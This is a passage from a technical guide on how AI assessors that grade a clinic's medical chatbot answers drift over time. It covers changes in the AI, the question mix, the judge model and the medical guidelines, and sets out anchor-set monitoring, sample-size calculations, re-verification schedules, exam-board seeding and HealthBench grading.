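These corrections don't change the assessor's verdict on any individual answer. Of the 8,000 answers it passed, roughly 1,100 are still bad, and the estimate doesn't show which ones.

An assessor's average score can be exactly right even when its verdicts contain no information about which answers are good. If 90% of an AI's answers are good and the assessor passes a random 90%, its average needs no correction. The assessor also agrees with physicians on 82% of answers (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), yet a bad answer is as likely to pass as a good one. Dorner and colleagues proved that such cases exist for every agreement rate from 50% to just under 100%.

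Errors can also cancel between groups of questions. Landesberg and Narayan warn that a system can pass their check on the average while its scores are wrong for some subgroup or for the very best and worst answers. Suppose 60 of the 300 questions in the clinic's table concerned medication. Physicians passed 36 of those answers (60%), and the assessor passed 50 (83%). Subtracting the overall correction of 7 points from the assessor's pass rate leaves 76%, which is still 16 points too high. The same correction makes the rate for all other questions 4 points too low.

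The clinic could calculate a separate correction for medication questions. But the assessor makes so many errors on them that the corrected estimate would have a standard error of more than 6 points, which is no better than using the 60 physician ratings alone.

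## How an assessor goes out of date

When the clinic tested its assessor, it agreed with the physicians on 85% of answers. That figure depends on which questions patients ask, how the AI answers them, how the assessor judges the answers, and how physicians judge them:

$$\text{agreement} = \sum_q P(q) \sum_a P(a \mid q)\,\mathbf{1}[f(q,a) = y(q,a)]$$

Here *P*(*q*) is the share of patients who ask question *q*, and *P*(*a* | *q*) is how often the AI replies to it with answer *a*. The assessor's verdict is *f*, the physicians' verdict is *y*, and the last term is 1 if the verdicts match and 0 if they don't. Drift has to come from a change in at least one of *P*(*q*), *P*(*a* | *q*), *f* and *y*, and each can change while the other three stay fixed.

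If the clinic updates its AI, patients ask the same questions but get different answers, though the assessor and the physicians would still judge any given answer as before. If the clinic starts to treat heart patients, only the mix of questions changes. If a provider updates the model behind the assessor, the assessor scores the same answers differently. If a new guideline comes out, physicians start to disagree with some of the assessor's verdicts, even though the questions, the answers and the verdicts stay the same.

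| What changed | Symptom | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system under assessment | Agreement is lower on the new AI's answers than on the old AI's | Physicians rate both AIs' answers to the same questions | Recalibrate, or retrain on the new answers |
| The mix of cases | Overall agreement changes, but agreement within each type of question doesn't | Compare the types of question with those in the test set | Reweight the results and collect ratings on rare or new types |
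| The assessor | Scores change on answers that haven't changed | Rescore the anchor set | Calibrate, rescore or withhold |
| The experts' standard | Physicians reject answers they used to accept, while anchor scores stay the same | Physicians rate old answers again without seeing their earlier ratings | Revise the rubric, rerate the affected answers, then update the assessor |

Several of these changes can happen at once. The Mayo Clinic's assistant and its judge ran on the same Google model, so one update could have changed both. Rescoring the anchor set and counting question types take no physician time, so the clinic should do those first.

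### New answers from a new AI

Singh and colleagues measured how well judges fine-tuned on older models' answers evaluate newer models' answers. They had nine models answer each question 20 times. On olympiad-style mathematics problems, four weaker models, released between June and October 2024, were right 17% to 26% of the time. Five stronger and mostly newer models, released between September 2024 and March 2025, were right 42% to 50% of the time. Each test item paired a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model, and both groups' answers covered the same problems.

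The team trained three judges with each of the three recipes described earlier: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and the two combined. All nine judges trained on the weaker models' answers did worse on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Retraining from scratch on the stronger models' answers raised accuracy on such answers by 0.3 to 2.0 points with supervised fine-tuning alone, and by at least 4.0 and up to 7.6 points with the other two recipes. Each test used about 2,500 pairs, which gives a single score a margin of error of about two points, so the smallest of these changes could be due to chance.

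The table shows the accuracy of the largest judge with the combined recipe.

| Training | Weaker, older models' answers | Stronger, newer models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| On weaker models' answers | 71.4% | 65.2% |
| On stronger models' answers | 68.5% | 71.1% |

The judge trained on weaker models' answers scored 6.2 points lower when tested on stronger models' answers, but out-of-date training may not explain the whole drop. The untrained judge also scored 2.7 points lower on the stronger models' answers, and the other two untrained judges scored 3.0 and 4.7 points lower, probably because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. The right-hand column is a cleaner measure because the test answers are the same throughout, and there out-of-date training lowered the score by 5.9 points.

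Retraining changed the nine judges' accuracy on the weaker models' answers by between −3.3 and +2.1 points. A clinic comparing its new AI with its old one can therefore probably use a retrained assessor for both, after checking it on each.

Continuing to train the old judge on new answers takes less compute than retraining from scratch. Singh and colleagues tried this with DPO only. On the stronger models' answers, their three judges gained 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points from continued training, compared with 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4 from retraining. Singh and colleagues concluded that continued training gave a more balanced judge because the gap between its scores on the stronger and weaker models' answers narrowed, but for two of the judges this was partly because they became worse on the weaker models' answers. Continued training went through the new data only once, compared with three times for retraining,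 so a longer run might have done better.

These figures don't transfer directly to the clinic. The study used questions with checkable answers, so the right verdict never depended on expert opinion. A new medical AI might write more persuasively, which could sway the physicians as well as the assessor. The loss also varies by subject. On multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, including law and business, judges lost only 0.1 to 1.8 points on the stronger models' answers and gained 1.3 to 4.4 points from retraining.

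### A different mix of questions

The clinic's assessor is much worse on medication questions than on others. It agreed with the physicians on 42 of the 60 medication answers (70%) and on 213 of the other 240 (89%). Suppose the clinic starts treating heart patients, and medication questions rise from 20% to 50% of the total. The assessor still judges each type of question as well as before, but overall agreement falls from 85% to 79%, and the number of bad answers it passes rises from about 1,100 to 1,700 in every 10,000.

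If the clinic saw only the overall figure, it might retrain the assessor to fix a fault that had been there from the start. Keeping separate figures for each type of question lets it use the new proportions to predict the fall, without any new ratings. It still has to decide whether an assessor that misses so many medication errors is acceptable now that medication questions are common.

Reweighting works only for types of question that the physicians have already rated. If heart patients ask about pacemakers for the first time, the clinic has no figure to reweight. The judges that Singh and colleagues trained usually did worse on unseen problems, even though these came from the same collection as the training problems. The largest drop was 10.2 points, more than any loss from moving to stronger models. A new kind of problem could cause a larger drop.

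### When the assessor itself changes

An assessor can change when its provider updates the underlying model or its owner edits the prompt. Li tried both on about 1,500 chatbot responses. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised the average helpfulness score by only 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, but 36% of the individual scores changed. Telling the original model to grade more strictly lowered the average by 0.15 and changed 55% of the scores.

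A newer model isn't reliably a better judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared judges on four collections of human judgements. Accuracy didn't change significantly between any two consecutive MiniMax releases from M2 to M2.7. On one collection, a Qwen 3 judge with 32 billion parameters had an accuracy of 76.9%, and one with 1.7 billion had an accuracy of 77.9%. Two equally accurate judges can be wrong about different answers, so they aren't necessarily interchangeable.

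Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied what happens to scores when a new version replaces an old one. Old and new versions of Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models scored machine-learning research proposals from a fixed pool of 348, using the same prompt. Zhang and Yang describe a judge's score for a proposal as

$$s = g(w \cdot z + b)$$

where *z* lists the judge's assessments of separate qualities, such as soundness and novelty, and *w* is the weight it gives to each. The constant *b* moves all scores up or down together, and *g* converts the result to the scoring scale. A new version can change *b*, *w* or *g*, and each change causes a different failure.

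**Shifted scale.** If only *b* changes, the new version is stricter or more lenient but ranks everything in the same order. Calibration corrects this. Qwen 3.6 came closest to this case, scoring proposals about a third of a standard deviation higher than Qwen 3.5 did.

If the weights *w* change, some pairs of answers swap places. Suppose the clinic's old assessor weights accuracy at 0.8 and completeness at 0.2, and the new version weights them at 0.4 and 0.6. One answer has 5 for accuracy and 2 for completeness, and another has 3 and 5. The old version scores them 4.4 and 3.4, and the new one scores them 3.2 and 4.2. Calibration can't undo this, because it preserves the order of the scores. The clinic has to rescore its old answers with the new version before comparing them with new answers, or keep using the old version.

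A small average difference between two versions can hide larger differences on particular groups of proposals. Gemma 4 was only 0.11 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 across the pool, which could be chance. But it was 0.80 stricter on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, and 0.43 more lenient on the third they had rated highest. This may well be an improvement, because Gemma 4 had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' ratings of soundness, while the other five models had 0.29 to 0.35. A new version that disagrees with the old one may be closer to the experts, so the clinic needs expert ratings to choose between them.

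An assessor loses discrimination when *g* becomes nearly flat, so that good and bad work get the same score. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, and its average was higher than version 3.1's. Calibration could correct the average, but it could not separate proposals with identical scores. Zhang and Yang's remedy is to withhold the new version.

The new Mistral model still wrote specific reasons for each score, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in its scores. Its scores for computer code also did not collapse to one value. The failure was therefore specific to the combination of model, prompt and task.

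The change also replaced 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. Picking 30% at random would replace 70% on average, so the new selection matched the old one only slightly better than a random selection would. With nearly all scores tied, the tie-breaking rule determined most of the selection. The old version was unreliable too, since 38% of its top group changed when it scored the pool twice. A later analysis by Zhang and Yang that allowed for such noise put the total turnover lower, at about 34%, probably because it handled ties differently. It attributed only about 14 percentage points of that turnover to the new version.

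Switching to another family of models usually replaced more of the top group than upgrading within a family did. The ranges were 40% to 77% for switches and 34% to 52% for upgrades in the same analysis.

Zhang and Yang also tested whether the versions differed because the newer ones knew more. They gave old and new Qwen and Gemma models the same background facts about each proposal, which hardly reduced the differences. The facts touched on only about 5% of the flaws that reviewers had found, so better evidence might have reduced the differences more.

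### Checking a new version before using it

To identify the failure before a new version scores anything important, Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls to the models. Their anchor set had 48 proposals: 12 sound, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary. The audit asks three questions in order:

1. Does the new version give more than half the proposals the same score, or separate sound from flawed proposals by less than 0.30 standard deviations? If so, withhold it.
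2. Do the two versions' rankings agree less with each other than each version's does with its own on a second scoring? If so, rescore everything or keep the old version.
3. Do the versions disagree on whether to accept more than 10% of the proposals? If so, calibrate.

With the thresholds fixed, they tried the audit on a change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and on a switch from DeepSeek's Flash model to its Pro model. Both times, they concluded that the new version needed calibration. They checked this for the GPT models on 220 other proposals. The two versions made different acceptance decisions on 33% of these proposals before calibration and on 19% afterwards.

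The audit has several weaknesses. Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing results from the first three pairs of models. Their estimates from the anchor set also overstated the shift for Gemma (0.30 standard deviations, against 0.11 in the pool) and understated it for GPT (0.45, against 0.73). They recommend a larger check whenever a result falls near a threshold. A pass also applies only to the kind of work in the anchor set, since Mistral behaved differently on proposals and code.

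The question about rankings may be too strict to be useful. In all four pairs for which Zhang and Yang report the comparison, the two versions agreed less with each other than each did with itself. That includes the GPT pair, so following the audit literally would have meant rescoring instead of calibrating. The clinic has a better test because its anchor set includes physicians' ratings. It can calibrate the new version on some anchors, compare it with the physicians on the rest, and apply the same acceptance rule as for the original assessor. If it also wants to compare this month's scores with last month's, it should still rescore last month's answers.

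The clinic can delay the problem by requesting a dated version of the model, but Zhang and Yang point out that a provider can still change how it runs that version. A downloaded model stays the same until the clinic replaces it.

### When the correct answer changes

Suppose a guideline tells patients to skip a certain tablet on the morning of surgery. A patient asks about it, the AI says to skip it, and both physicians pass the answer. The clinic adds the answer to its anchor set. Overnight, a new guideline tells patients to take the tablet.

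| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Stored rating | Pass | Pass |
| Assessor's verdict | Pass | Pass |
| Correct verdict | Pass | Fail |

An anchor check compares the first two rows, so it shows perfect agreement on both days. By Tuesday, the assessor is passing advice that physicians would reject, and it would probably also fail an answer that correctly told the patient to take the tablet. A larger anchor set wouldn't help, because every rating in it would date from before the change.

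Suppose the anchor set has 100 answers, the assessor matches all the stored ratings, and four of the answers say to skip this tablet. On Tuesday, the assessor still matches all 100 stored ratings, but four of those ratings are now wrong. If the developer adds the new guideline to the prompt and the assessor applies it correctly, it will be right on all 100 answers, but its agreement with the stored ratings will fall to 96%. The anchor check would then report drift just after the developer fixed the problem. Li's method for monitoring judges depends on such a set, and he acknowledges that it assumes the human labels remain valid. If the standard changes, someone has to update the labels.

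The clinic therefore has to find out about changes in the standard from outside the anchor set, by monitoring new guidelines and asking its physicians. When it learns of one, it should mark the affected ratings as expired and have physicians rerate those answers under a new version of the rubric. It should also have them rerate a random sample of the others, because a search for the tablet's name could miss an answer that says only to "skip your morning medicines".

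### Stricter physicians and new panel members

Physicians may also reject more answers when medicine hasn't changed. They may expect more after reading thousands of good answers, or the clinic may have replaced one of them with someone stricter. In either case, retraining the assessor could teach it a temporary shift in the physicians' standards or one physician's preferences.

To tell these apart, the clinic can mix 100 stored answers in with new ones and have the physicians rate them all without seeing the earlier ratings. Some ratings will change by chance, and the answers repeated in the original rating round show roughly how many to expect. If more ratings change than that, the clinic should look at which ones changed.

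A real change of standard affects particular topics. In the tablet example, physicians would reverse their earlier pass and fail ratings, and they could all cite the same guideline and its date. Ratings on unrelated topics, such as wound care, would stay about the same.

If the physicians have only become stricter, most changes will be from pass to fail, spread across many topics, with no new rule to explain them. If the clinic wants the higher standard, it should write it into the rubric, have physicians rerate the old answers, and treat it as a change of standard from then on. If not, it can leave the assessor unchanged and show the physicians some earlier answers with their agreed ratings before each session. Recalibrating the assessor would bring agreement back up, but it would also raise the clinic's standard before the clinic had decided whether it wanted that.

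If the change comes from a new panel member, the physician who stayed will mostly repeat her earlier ratings, and the newcomer's ratings will differ from those. Few HealthBench physicians were consistently strict or lenient, so a new member will often make little difference. But in a panel of two, one unusually strict newcomer supplies half the ratings. The clinic should replace one physician at a time and have the newcomer rate some answers that the departing physician has already rated. If it replaces both at once and the old and new physicians have rated no answers in common, it won't be able to tell a stricter panel from a change in medical opinion.

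## Deciding when to re-verify

Re-verification takes physician time whether or not anything has changed, so the clinic needs a rule for when to do it. It can re-verify on fixed dates, after a known event such as a new model version, guideline or group of patients, or when it measures a fall in the assessor's agreement with its physicians.

### Calendar, event or measured fall

Checks on fixed dates are easy to plan, but the assessor can get worse between them without anyone noticing. Suppose the clinic checks every 13 weeks, and the day after a check something changes that makes the assessor pass 600 more bad answers a week, as the arrival of heart patients did in the earlier example. By the next check, it will have passed about 7,800 more bad answers.

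A check triggered by an event is well timed if the clinic hears about the event. But providers update hosted models without changing the version name, according to Chishti's *Test Before You Deploy* (2026). Such a model may have been trained further, compressed to save memory, or given different hidden instructions (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026).

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tracked 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months, recording the probabilities behind a single token of output. It found 37 suspected changes, on 29 of the models. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because anyone can download the original. Two providers said they couldn't share details, and one of them added that it makes changes regularly. Many of the 37 could be harmless, since a small shift in probabilities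 may not alter any verdict, but a clinic that relied on announcements wouldn't know which ones were.

Other changes have no date at all. Patients' questions shift gradually, and physicians may become stricter over several months.

A measured fall in agreement can reveal any of these changes, including ones nobody thought to look for. But the clinic can measure agreement only if physicians keep rating current answers, and the fewer they rate, the longer it takes to detect a fall. The assessor's pass rate can't replace this measurement, because it also falls when the clinic's AI gets worse and the assessor correctly fails more answers.

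### A measured trigger against a calendar

Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, compared these two triggers on streams of 500 turns from German and English conversations with shopping chatbots. They treated the average of three human ratings, from 1 to 5, as the correct score for each turn. After turn 214, they abruptly changed the mix of conversations so that the proportions of high and low scores shifted.

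On the calendar schedule, software revised the judge's prompt after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417. With the measured trigger, it revised the prompt whenever the judge's average error over the last 20 or 50 turns reached 0.4 or 0.6 points. The software used one of two revision methods. In Rubric Synthesis, a stronger model writes twelve new rubrics from recent examples, and the software keeps the best performer, which may be the old one. GEPA maintains a population of prompts and has a model suggest improvements based on how they performed. The table shows the median error over the whole stream.

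| Method | Calendar | Measured trigger, best setting | Measured trigger, worst setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric Synthesis | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| GEPA | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

Both methods performed best at the most sensitive setting, a 20-turn window and a threshold of 0.4. This setting also revised the prompt most often, so the lower error may come from more revisions as well as better timing. A calendar with equally frequent revisions would have been a fairer comparison. The results also come from only three streams per setting and one judge model.

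Recovery after the shift was incomplete. With Rubric Synthesis run on the calendar schedule, the judge's error relative to the original, unrevised prompt was 58% lower just before the shift, 12% higher just after it, and 25% lower by the end of the stream. Most other combinations of method and judge model also ended with a smaller advantage over the original prompt than they had before the shift.

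On another kind of stream, the first scheduled revision after the shift didn't help: the error was 78% higher than the original prompt's before the revision and 106% higher after it. The choice of examples may explain this. At turn 265, the software wrote new rubrics from turns 164 to 265, about half of which came from before the shift, and chose between them using turns 96 to 163, all from before the shift. A clinic that revises its assessor after a change should therefore test the revision on answers from after the change.

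Kleinkop and colleagues also gave the software a correct human score immediately after every turn, though they acknowledge that real feedback is late, sparse and disputed. The clinic wouldn't need an assessor if it had physician ratings for every answer. If its physicians rate 20 answers a week, a 20-turn window takes a week to fill, and the AI gives 10,000 answers in that time.

### How many ratings reveal a fall

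Suppose the clinic wants to notice if agreement falls from 85% to 78%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when agreement is still 85%, and wants an 80% chance of an alarm when agreement is really 78%. The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 1.645 and 0.84, so the number of freshly rated answers it needs is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15} + 0.84\sqrt{0.78 \times 0.22}}{0.85 - 0.78}\right)^2 \approx 179$$

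The clinic flags a problem if the assessor agrees with the physicians on 144 or fewer of the 179 answers. Two physicians rate each answer, which takes 36 hours in total and, at 20 answers a week, is spread over nine weeks.

Detecting a fall to 65% takes about 25 answers, while detecting a fall to 82% takes about 920. The 179 answers would also include about 36 on medication, where agreement started at 70%. That is just enough to detect a fall to 50% on those questions, so the clinic could miss a smaller but still serious decline in the group where errors matter most. The clinic can analyse medication answers separately and have physicians rate more of them.

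The calculation treats 85% as a fixed standard that the assessor has to meet. If the clinic instead wants to show that agreement has fallen since the original test, it also has to allow for chance variation in that test, which covered only 300 answers. It would then need roughly 500 new answers.

Netflix collects ratings at a much higher rate for the judge that checks its explanations of why it recommends a film or series. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a weekly sample of about 300 explanations, each rated by at least three people. The sample includes explanations that the judge accepted at once, accepted after revision, and rejected, with extra weight on new titles. At six minutes per rating, the same scheme would take 90 physician hours a week at the clinic.

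Netflix uses a threshold that varies with its raters' scores. It scores the judge and each rater against the majority verdict and raises an alert if the judge is more than two standard deviations below the average rater. Suppose three raters match the majority 90%, 86% and 82% of the time. Their average is 86% and the standard deviation is 4 points, so the judge must reach 78% to avoid an alert. In a week of harder cases, raters tend to disagree more and the threshold drops.

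This keeps hard cases from counting against the judge, but with three raters, one careless rater can lower the requirement too far. If the third rater matches only 60% of the time, the requirement falls to about 46%, and the judge could get much worse without triggering an alert. The clinic should therefore combine any such rule with a fixed minimum.

During a five-week test, the judge stayed within the limits in every weekly sample, including on new titles, so the alert never triggered retuning and that part of the system remains untested in live use. Reviewers still found problems that the agreement figures didn't show. Some explanations compared stand-up specials that shared tags but came from very different cultural settings, and others met every criterion but were confusing to read. When a problem like this recurs, Netflix revises the guidelines for raters and then the judge's rubric.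 The clinic's physicians should likewise write down what bothers them about an answer, even if the rubric doesn't cover it.

### Why repeated testing causes false alarms

The 5% false-alarm rate holds for one test on a batch of planned size. If the clinic repeats the test after every new rating, each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm. Li measured this effect with a z-test, a standard test for a difference in averages, repeated on a moving window of recent scores. The test raised false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed, and on 67% in a second dataset.

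The clinic can avoid this by testing only when a batch is complete. A monitor that runs continuously needs a measure of evidence that stays valid however often someone checks it. Li built one for a related problem, which is that scores may fall because the AI got worse or because the assessor got stricter, and no one can tell which from the scores alone.

Li's monitor uses an anchor set. At regular positions in the stream of new answers, the current assessor rescores one randomly chosen anchor. If *y* is its score and *h* the human rating, both from 0 to 1, the gap statistic is

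$$g = \frac{y - h + 1}{2}$$

which is 0.5 when the two are equal and lower when the assessor is stricter than the humans. Before monitoring begins, the original assessor scores all the anchors, and its average gap *g*₀ becomes the baseline.

Evidence then accumulates like winnings from a series of bets. Picture a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the assessor has become stricter. Each rescored anchor multiplies the money by

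$$1 + \lambda\,(g_0 - g)$$

where λ is the size of the bet, which depends only on earlier anchors. If the assessor hasn't changed, *g*₀ − *g* averages zero and the gambler gains nothing on average. The chance of ever reaching $100 is then at most 1 in 100, however long the betting continues. For answers scored on five qualities, Li runs ten bets, one for "stricter" and one for "more lenient" on each quality, and raises an alarm when any of them reaches $100. The total chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 10%.

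Suppose the baseline is 0.5 and the assessor now gives 0.55 to an anchor that humans rated 0.75. The gap is 0.40, so a bet with λ = 1 multiplies the gambler's money by 1.10. If every anchor had this gap, the gambler would pass $100 after 49 anchors. Real gaps vary, so the money falls as well as rises.

A separate set of bets tests for a fall in the quality of new answers. An alarm from these bets could mean a worse AI or a stricter assessor, so Li's monitor waits for a set number of further positions, called the guard window. If the anchors raise an alarm before the window closes, the monitor attributes the problem to the assessor, because a worse AI can't alter the assessor's scores on old answers. Otherwise, it attributes the problem to the AI. With a guard window of 300, for example, the monitor attributes an alarm about new answers at position 600 to the AI only if the anchors have raised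 no alarm by position 900.

Li tested this on simulated streams of 1,200 items in which the assessor changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash at position 300. The table shows how often the monitor detected the change in 60 runs.

| Anchors | One rescored at | Caught, chatbot answers | Caught, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | every 20th position | 7% | 7% |
| 150 | every 8th position | 62% | 38% |
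| 200 | every 5th position | 100% | 83% |

With the largest anchor set, the median delay on chatbot answers was 498 positions, or about 100 rescored anchors. When the monitor rescored an anchor at every 20th position, it rescored only 45 between the change and the end of the stream. Most of the failures in the first row are therefore probably due to too little evidence, and the monitor might have caught more changes in a longer stream. A later comparison in the same preprint gives 97% instead of the 100%, probably because two of the 60 alarms came before the change.

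The monitor never attributed this version change to the AI, but this was an easy test because the new version was more lenient and the other bets detect only falling scores. A stricter prompt was a harder test. With a guard window of 50 positions, the monitor wrongly attributed the change to the AI in 29 of 120 runs on chatbot answers. Widening the window to 300 positions reduced these errors to 10 and eliminated them on summaries.

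These results come from a single-author preprint, and all 60 runs replay the same version change on items from the same collection. They show that the method can reliably detect that change, but give little evidence of how it would handle others. For instance, it has less power to detect a change confined to one topic, because it pools all the anchors.

When the standard changes, the monitor needs a new baseline and fresh human ratings for the anchors. Li leaves open how often to refresh them.

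The clinic could rescore the same 100 anchors once a week for about $5. It doesn't need to rescore one at every fifth answer, which would mean 2,000 a week. Reusing the same anchors would also let it compare each score with the assessor's earlier score for the same answer, which should reveal small changes sooner than Li's random draws.

### Choosing an interval

The clinic can afford to check anchors every week, but not to check against physicians that often. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) weighs the cost of retraining against "staleness cost", the harm from continuing to use an old model. The clinic can decide when to re-verify in the same way, by weighing the cost of a physician check against the harm from relying on an assessor that may be out of date.

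Let *C* be the cost of a check, including any correction that follows. Suppose the weekly cost of staleness is zero just after a check and then grows by *g* every week (this *g* has nothing to do with Li's gap). After *T* weeks it has reached *gT*, so its average is *gT*/2. Checking every *T* weeks therefore costs, per week,

$$\frac{C}{T} + \frac{gT}{2}$$

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the cheapest interval:

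$$-\frac{C}{T^2} + \frac{g}{2} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{g}}$$

Suppose a check takes 80 hours of work, with 36 spent rating 179 answers and the rest spent investigating disagreements and correcting the assessor. If the weekly loss from staleness grows by 2.5 hours each week, the best interval between checks is √(160/2.5), or 8 weeks. If the loss grows four times as fast, by 10 hours each week, the best interval only halves, to 4 weeks.

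The clinic will have to guess *g* at first, but a rough guess is good enough. With *g* = 2.5, the total is 20 hours a week if the clinic checks every 8 weeks, and 25 if it checks every 4 or every 16.

The model assumes that staleness grows steadily, that every check finds the whole problem and fixes it, and that *C* and *g* don't change. The clinic must also use its own judgement to express harm to patients in the same units as physician time. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) adds that the best schedule depends on how the machine learning model will perform in future, which the clinic doesn't know when it sets the interval.

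Steady growth is the least realistic assumption, since a new guideline takes effect on a single day. But the formula still works roughly for sudden changes if they are rare. If one occurs every 40 weeks on average and loses 100 hours a week until someone finds it, the expected weekly loss grows by 100/40 = 2.5 hours each week, and the best interval is again about 8 weeks. The loss also depends on what patients ask, so an assessor that is wrong about one tablet does little harm in a month when nobody mentions it.

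### How exam boards catch drifting markers

Large examinations have the same problem with human markers, whose standards can change over weeks of marking. *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2016) describes how exam boards monitor the marking of GCSEs and A levels, the main school exams in England. Before marking starts, senior examiners choose some students' answers and agree on a "definitive" mark for each. Software then mixes these answers, called seeds, into each examiner's work, typically at a rate of about 5%. The examiner doesn't know which answers are seeds and can't see the agreed mark.

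If the examiner's mark is within a set tolerance, they carry on marking. If not, the board may give them guidance, retrain them or stop them from marking. *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026), from the exam regulator Ofqual, adds that boards may check and correct the marking the examiner has already done.

Seeds have some of the same weaknesses as anchors. Rhead and colleagues warn that the definitive mark may itself be wrong, especially where most examiners agree on a different one. Examiners who get feedback on a seed may also recognise it if they see it again. A board that removed the seeds on which examiners often fail would make its marking look better but weaken the check. For the same reason, the clinic should not drop awkward answers from its anchor set. Like any test set, the anchors also have to stay out of the assessor's training data and prompt examples.

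The clinic can use seeding with its physicians too, by mixing a few stored answers into each week's new ones instead of organising a separate exercise. For long exam answers, some boards also have two examiners mark the same response independently, as the clinic's physicians already do.

### A schedule for one year

Suppose the clinic uses its assessor to choose which answers physicians read first and to report on quality, but not to withhold answers. With two physicians rating each answer, the clinic could plan the year as follows.

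| When | What the clinic does | Physician hours |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | Rescores 100 anchors and counts the types of question | 0 |
| Every week | Has physicians rate 23 new answers, chosen at random, and 3 stored ones | 5.2 a week |
| Every 8 weeks | Tests agreement on the 184 new answers collected since the last check | Included above |
| Before a new version of its AI goes live | Has physicians rate 100 of the new version's answers | 20 |
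| Before a new version of the assessor goes live | Audits it on the anchors and compares it with physicians' ratings | A few, if results are unclear |
| When a guideline changes | Withdraws the affected ratings and has physicians rate about 25 anchors again | 5 |
| When a new group of patients arrives | Has physicians rate 60 answers to that group | 12 |

The weekly ratings take 270 hours over the year. With two new versions of the AI, one new guideline and one new group of patients, the total is about 330 hours, or roughly eight weeks of one physician's time. This doesn't include investigating and correcting problems. The checks before a new version follow Chishti's proposal that users test an update against fixed standards in each area of risk and block it if it fails. If the provider changes a model without notice, the weekly anchors are the clinic's first chance to detect the change.

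The clinic should also decide in advance when to suspend the assessor. It should suspend the assessor immediately if the anchor scores change beyond their usual variation and nobody can explain why, or if physicians find that the assessor passed two dangerous answers of the same kind within eight weeks. If a new guideline affects safety, the clinic can suspend the assessor on that topic alone until the assessor passes a test on the rerated answers.

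The eight-week test raises an alarm if it produces fewer than 148 matches out of 184. With six tests a year and a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 26%, so after an alarm the clinic might have physicians rate another 184 answers within two weeks and suspend the assessor only if that batch also falls below the threshold. This makes a false suspension very unlikely, but if agreement has really fallen to 78%, both batches will fall below the threshold only about two times in three. If the assessor withheld answers from patients, the clinic should suspend it at the first alarm, because waiting would do more harm.

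During a suspension, physicians again read randomly chosen answers, and the clinic reports quality from their ratings alone. Like an examiner who has failed on seeds, the assessor has to pass the original acceptance rule on new answers before it returns to use. The clinic also has to deal with the verdicts given since the last successful check, perhaps 80,000 of them. Rescoring them with the corrected assessor would cost about $4,000, and physicians could then read the answers whose verdicts changed from pass to fail, starting with those on medication.

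## Assessors in medicine

HealthBench (Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) is the main public example of an assessor built on physicians' judgement. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each of 5,000 conversations about health, with more than 48,000 criteria in total. Each criterion is worth up to 10 points, or down to −10 if it describes something an answer shouldn't contain. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) quotes two of the criteria. One gives an answer 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and the other deducts 8 for telling a patient who missed a dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, to take a double dose.

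GPT-4.1 decides, one criterion at a time, whether the answer meets it. If *p* is the number of points for a criterion, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{sum of } p \text{ over the criteria met}}{\text{sum of all positive } p}$$

Suppose a rubric about a missed warfarin dose gives 7 points for telling the patient to call the clinic, 5 for asking when the dose was due and 3 for listing the signs of bleeding, and takes off 8 for advising a double dose. An answer that meets only the first two criteria scores 12/15, or 80%. If it also advises a double dose, it scores 4/15, or 27%.

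The method makes large studies practical. Agnoli and colleagues, whose coders had no clinical training, used it to grade Google's AI-written search summaries on 41,180 criteria. At one minute per criterion, physicians would have needed nearly 690 hours.

### How closely graders match physicians

Arora and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with those of physicians and found a balanced F1 of 0.709. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the test on 3,000 examples and got 0.707, against 0.681 for physicians compared with one another. GPT-4.1 therefore agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another, although their own agreement is low.

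*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* reports that physicians marked 77.0% of criteria as met and split on 22.5% of cases. If two physicians judge each of 100 cases, they give 46 "not met" verdicts between them, and 22 or 23 of those come from split cases. So when one physician finds that an answer fails a criterion, the other agrees only about half the time, compared with 85% of the time for "met" verdicts. The average of these two agreement rates is 0.68, the same as the F1 between physicians.

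This comparison covered only 34 general criteria that recur across conversations, while most of HealthBench's criteria apply to only one conversation. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) tested graders on these conversation-specific criteria in *JHealthBench-L*. They adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan, and physicians graded one answer to nearly all of them, giving 997 verdicts. Two physicians working independently had a balanced F1 of 0.756. All nine grader set-ups scored higher against the final verdicts, from 0.795 for GPT-6.1-Sol to 0.851 for Qwen3.8-27B.

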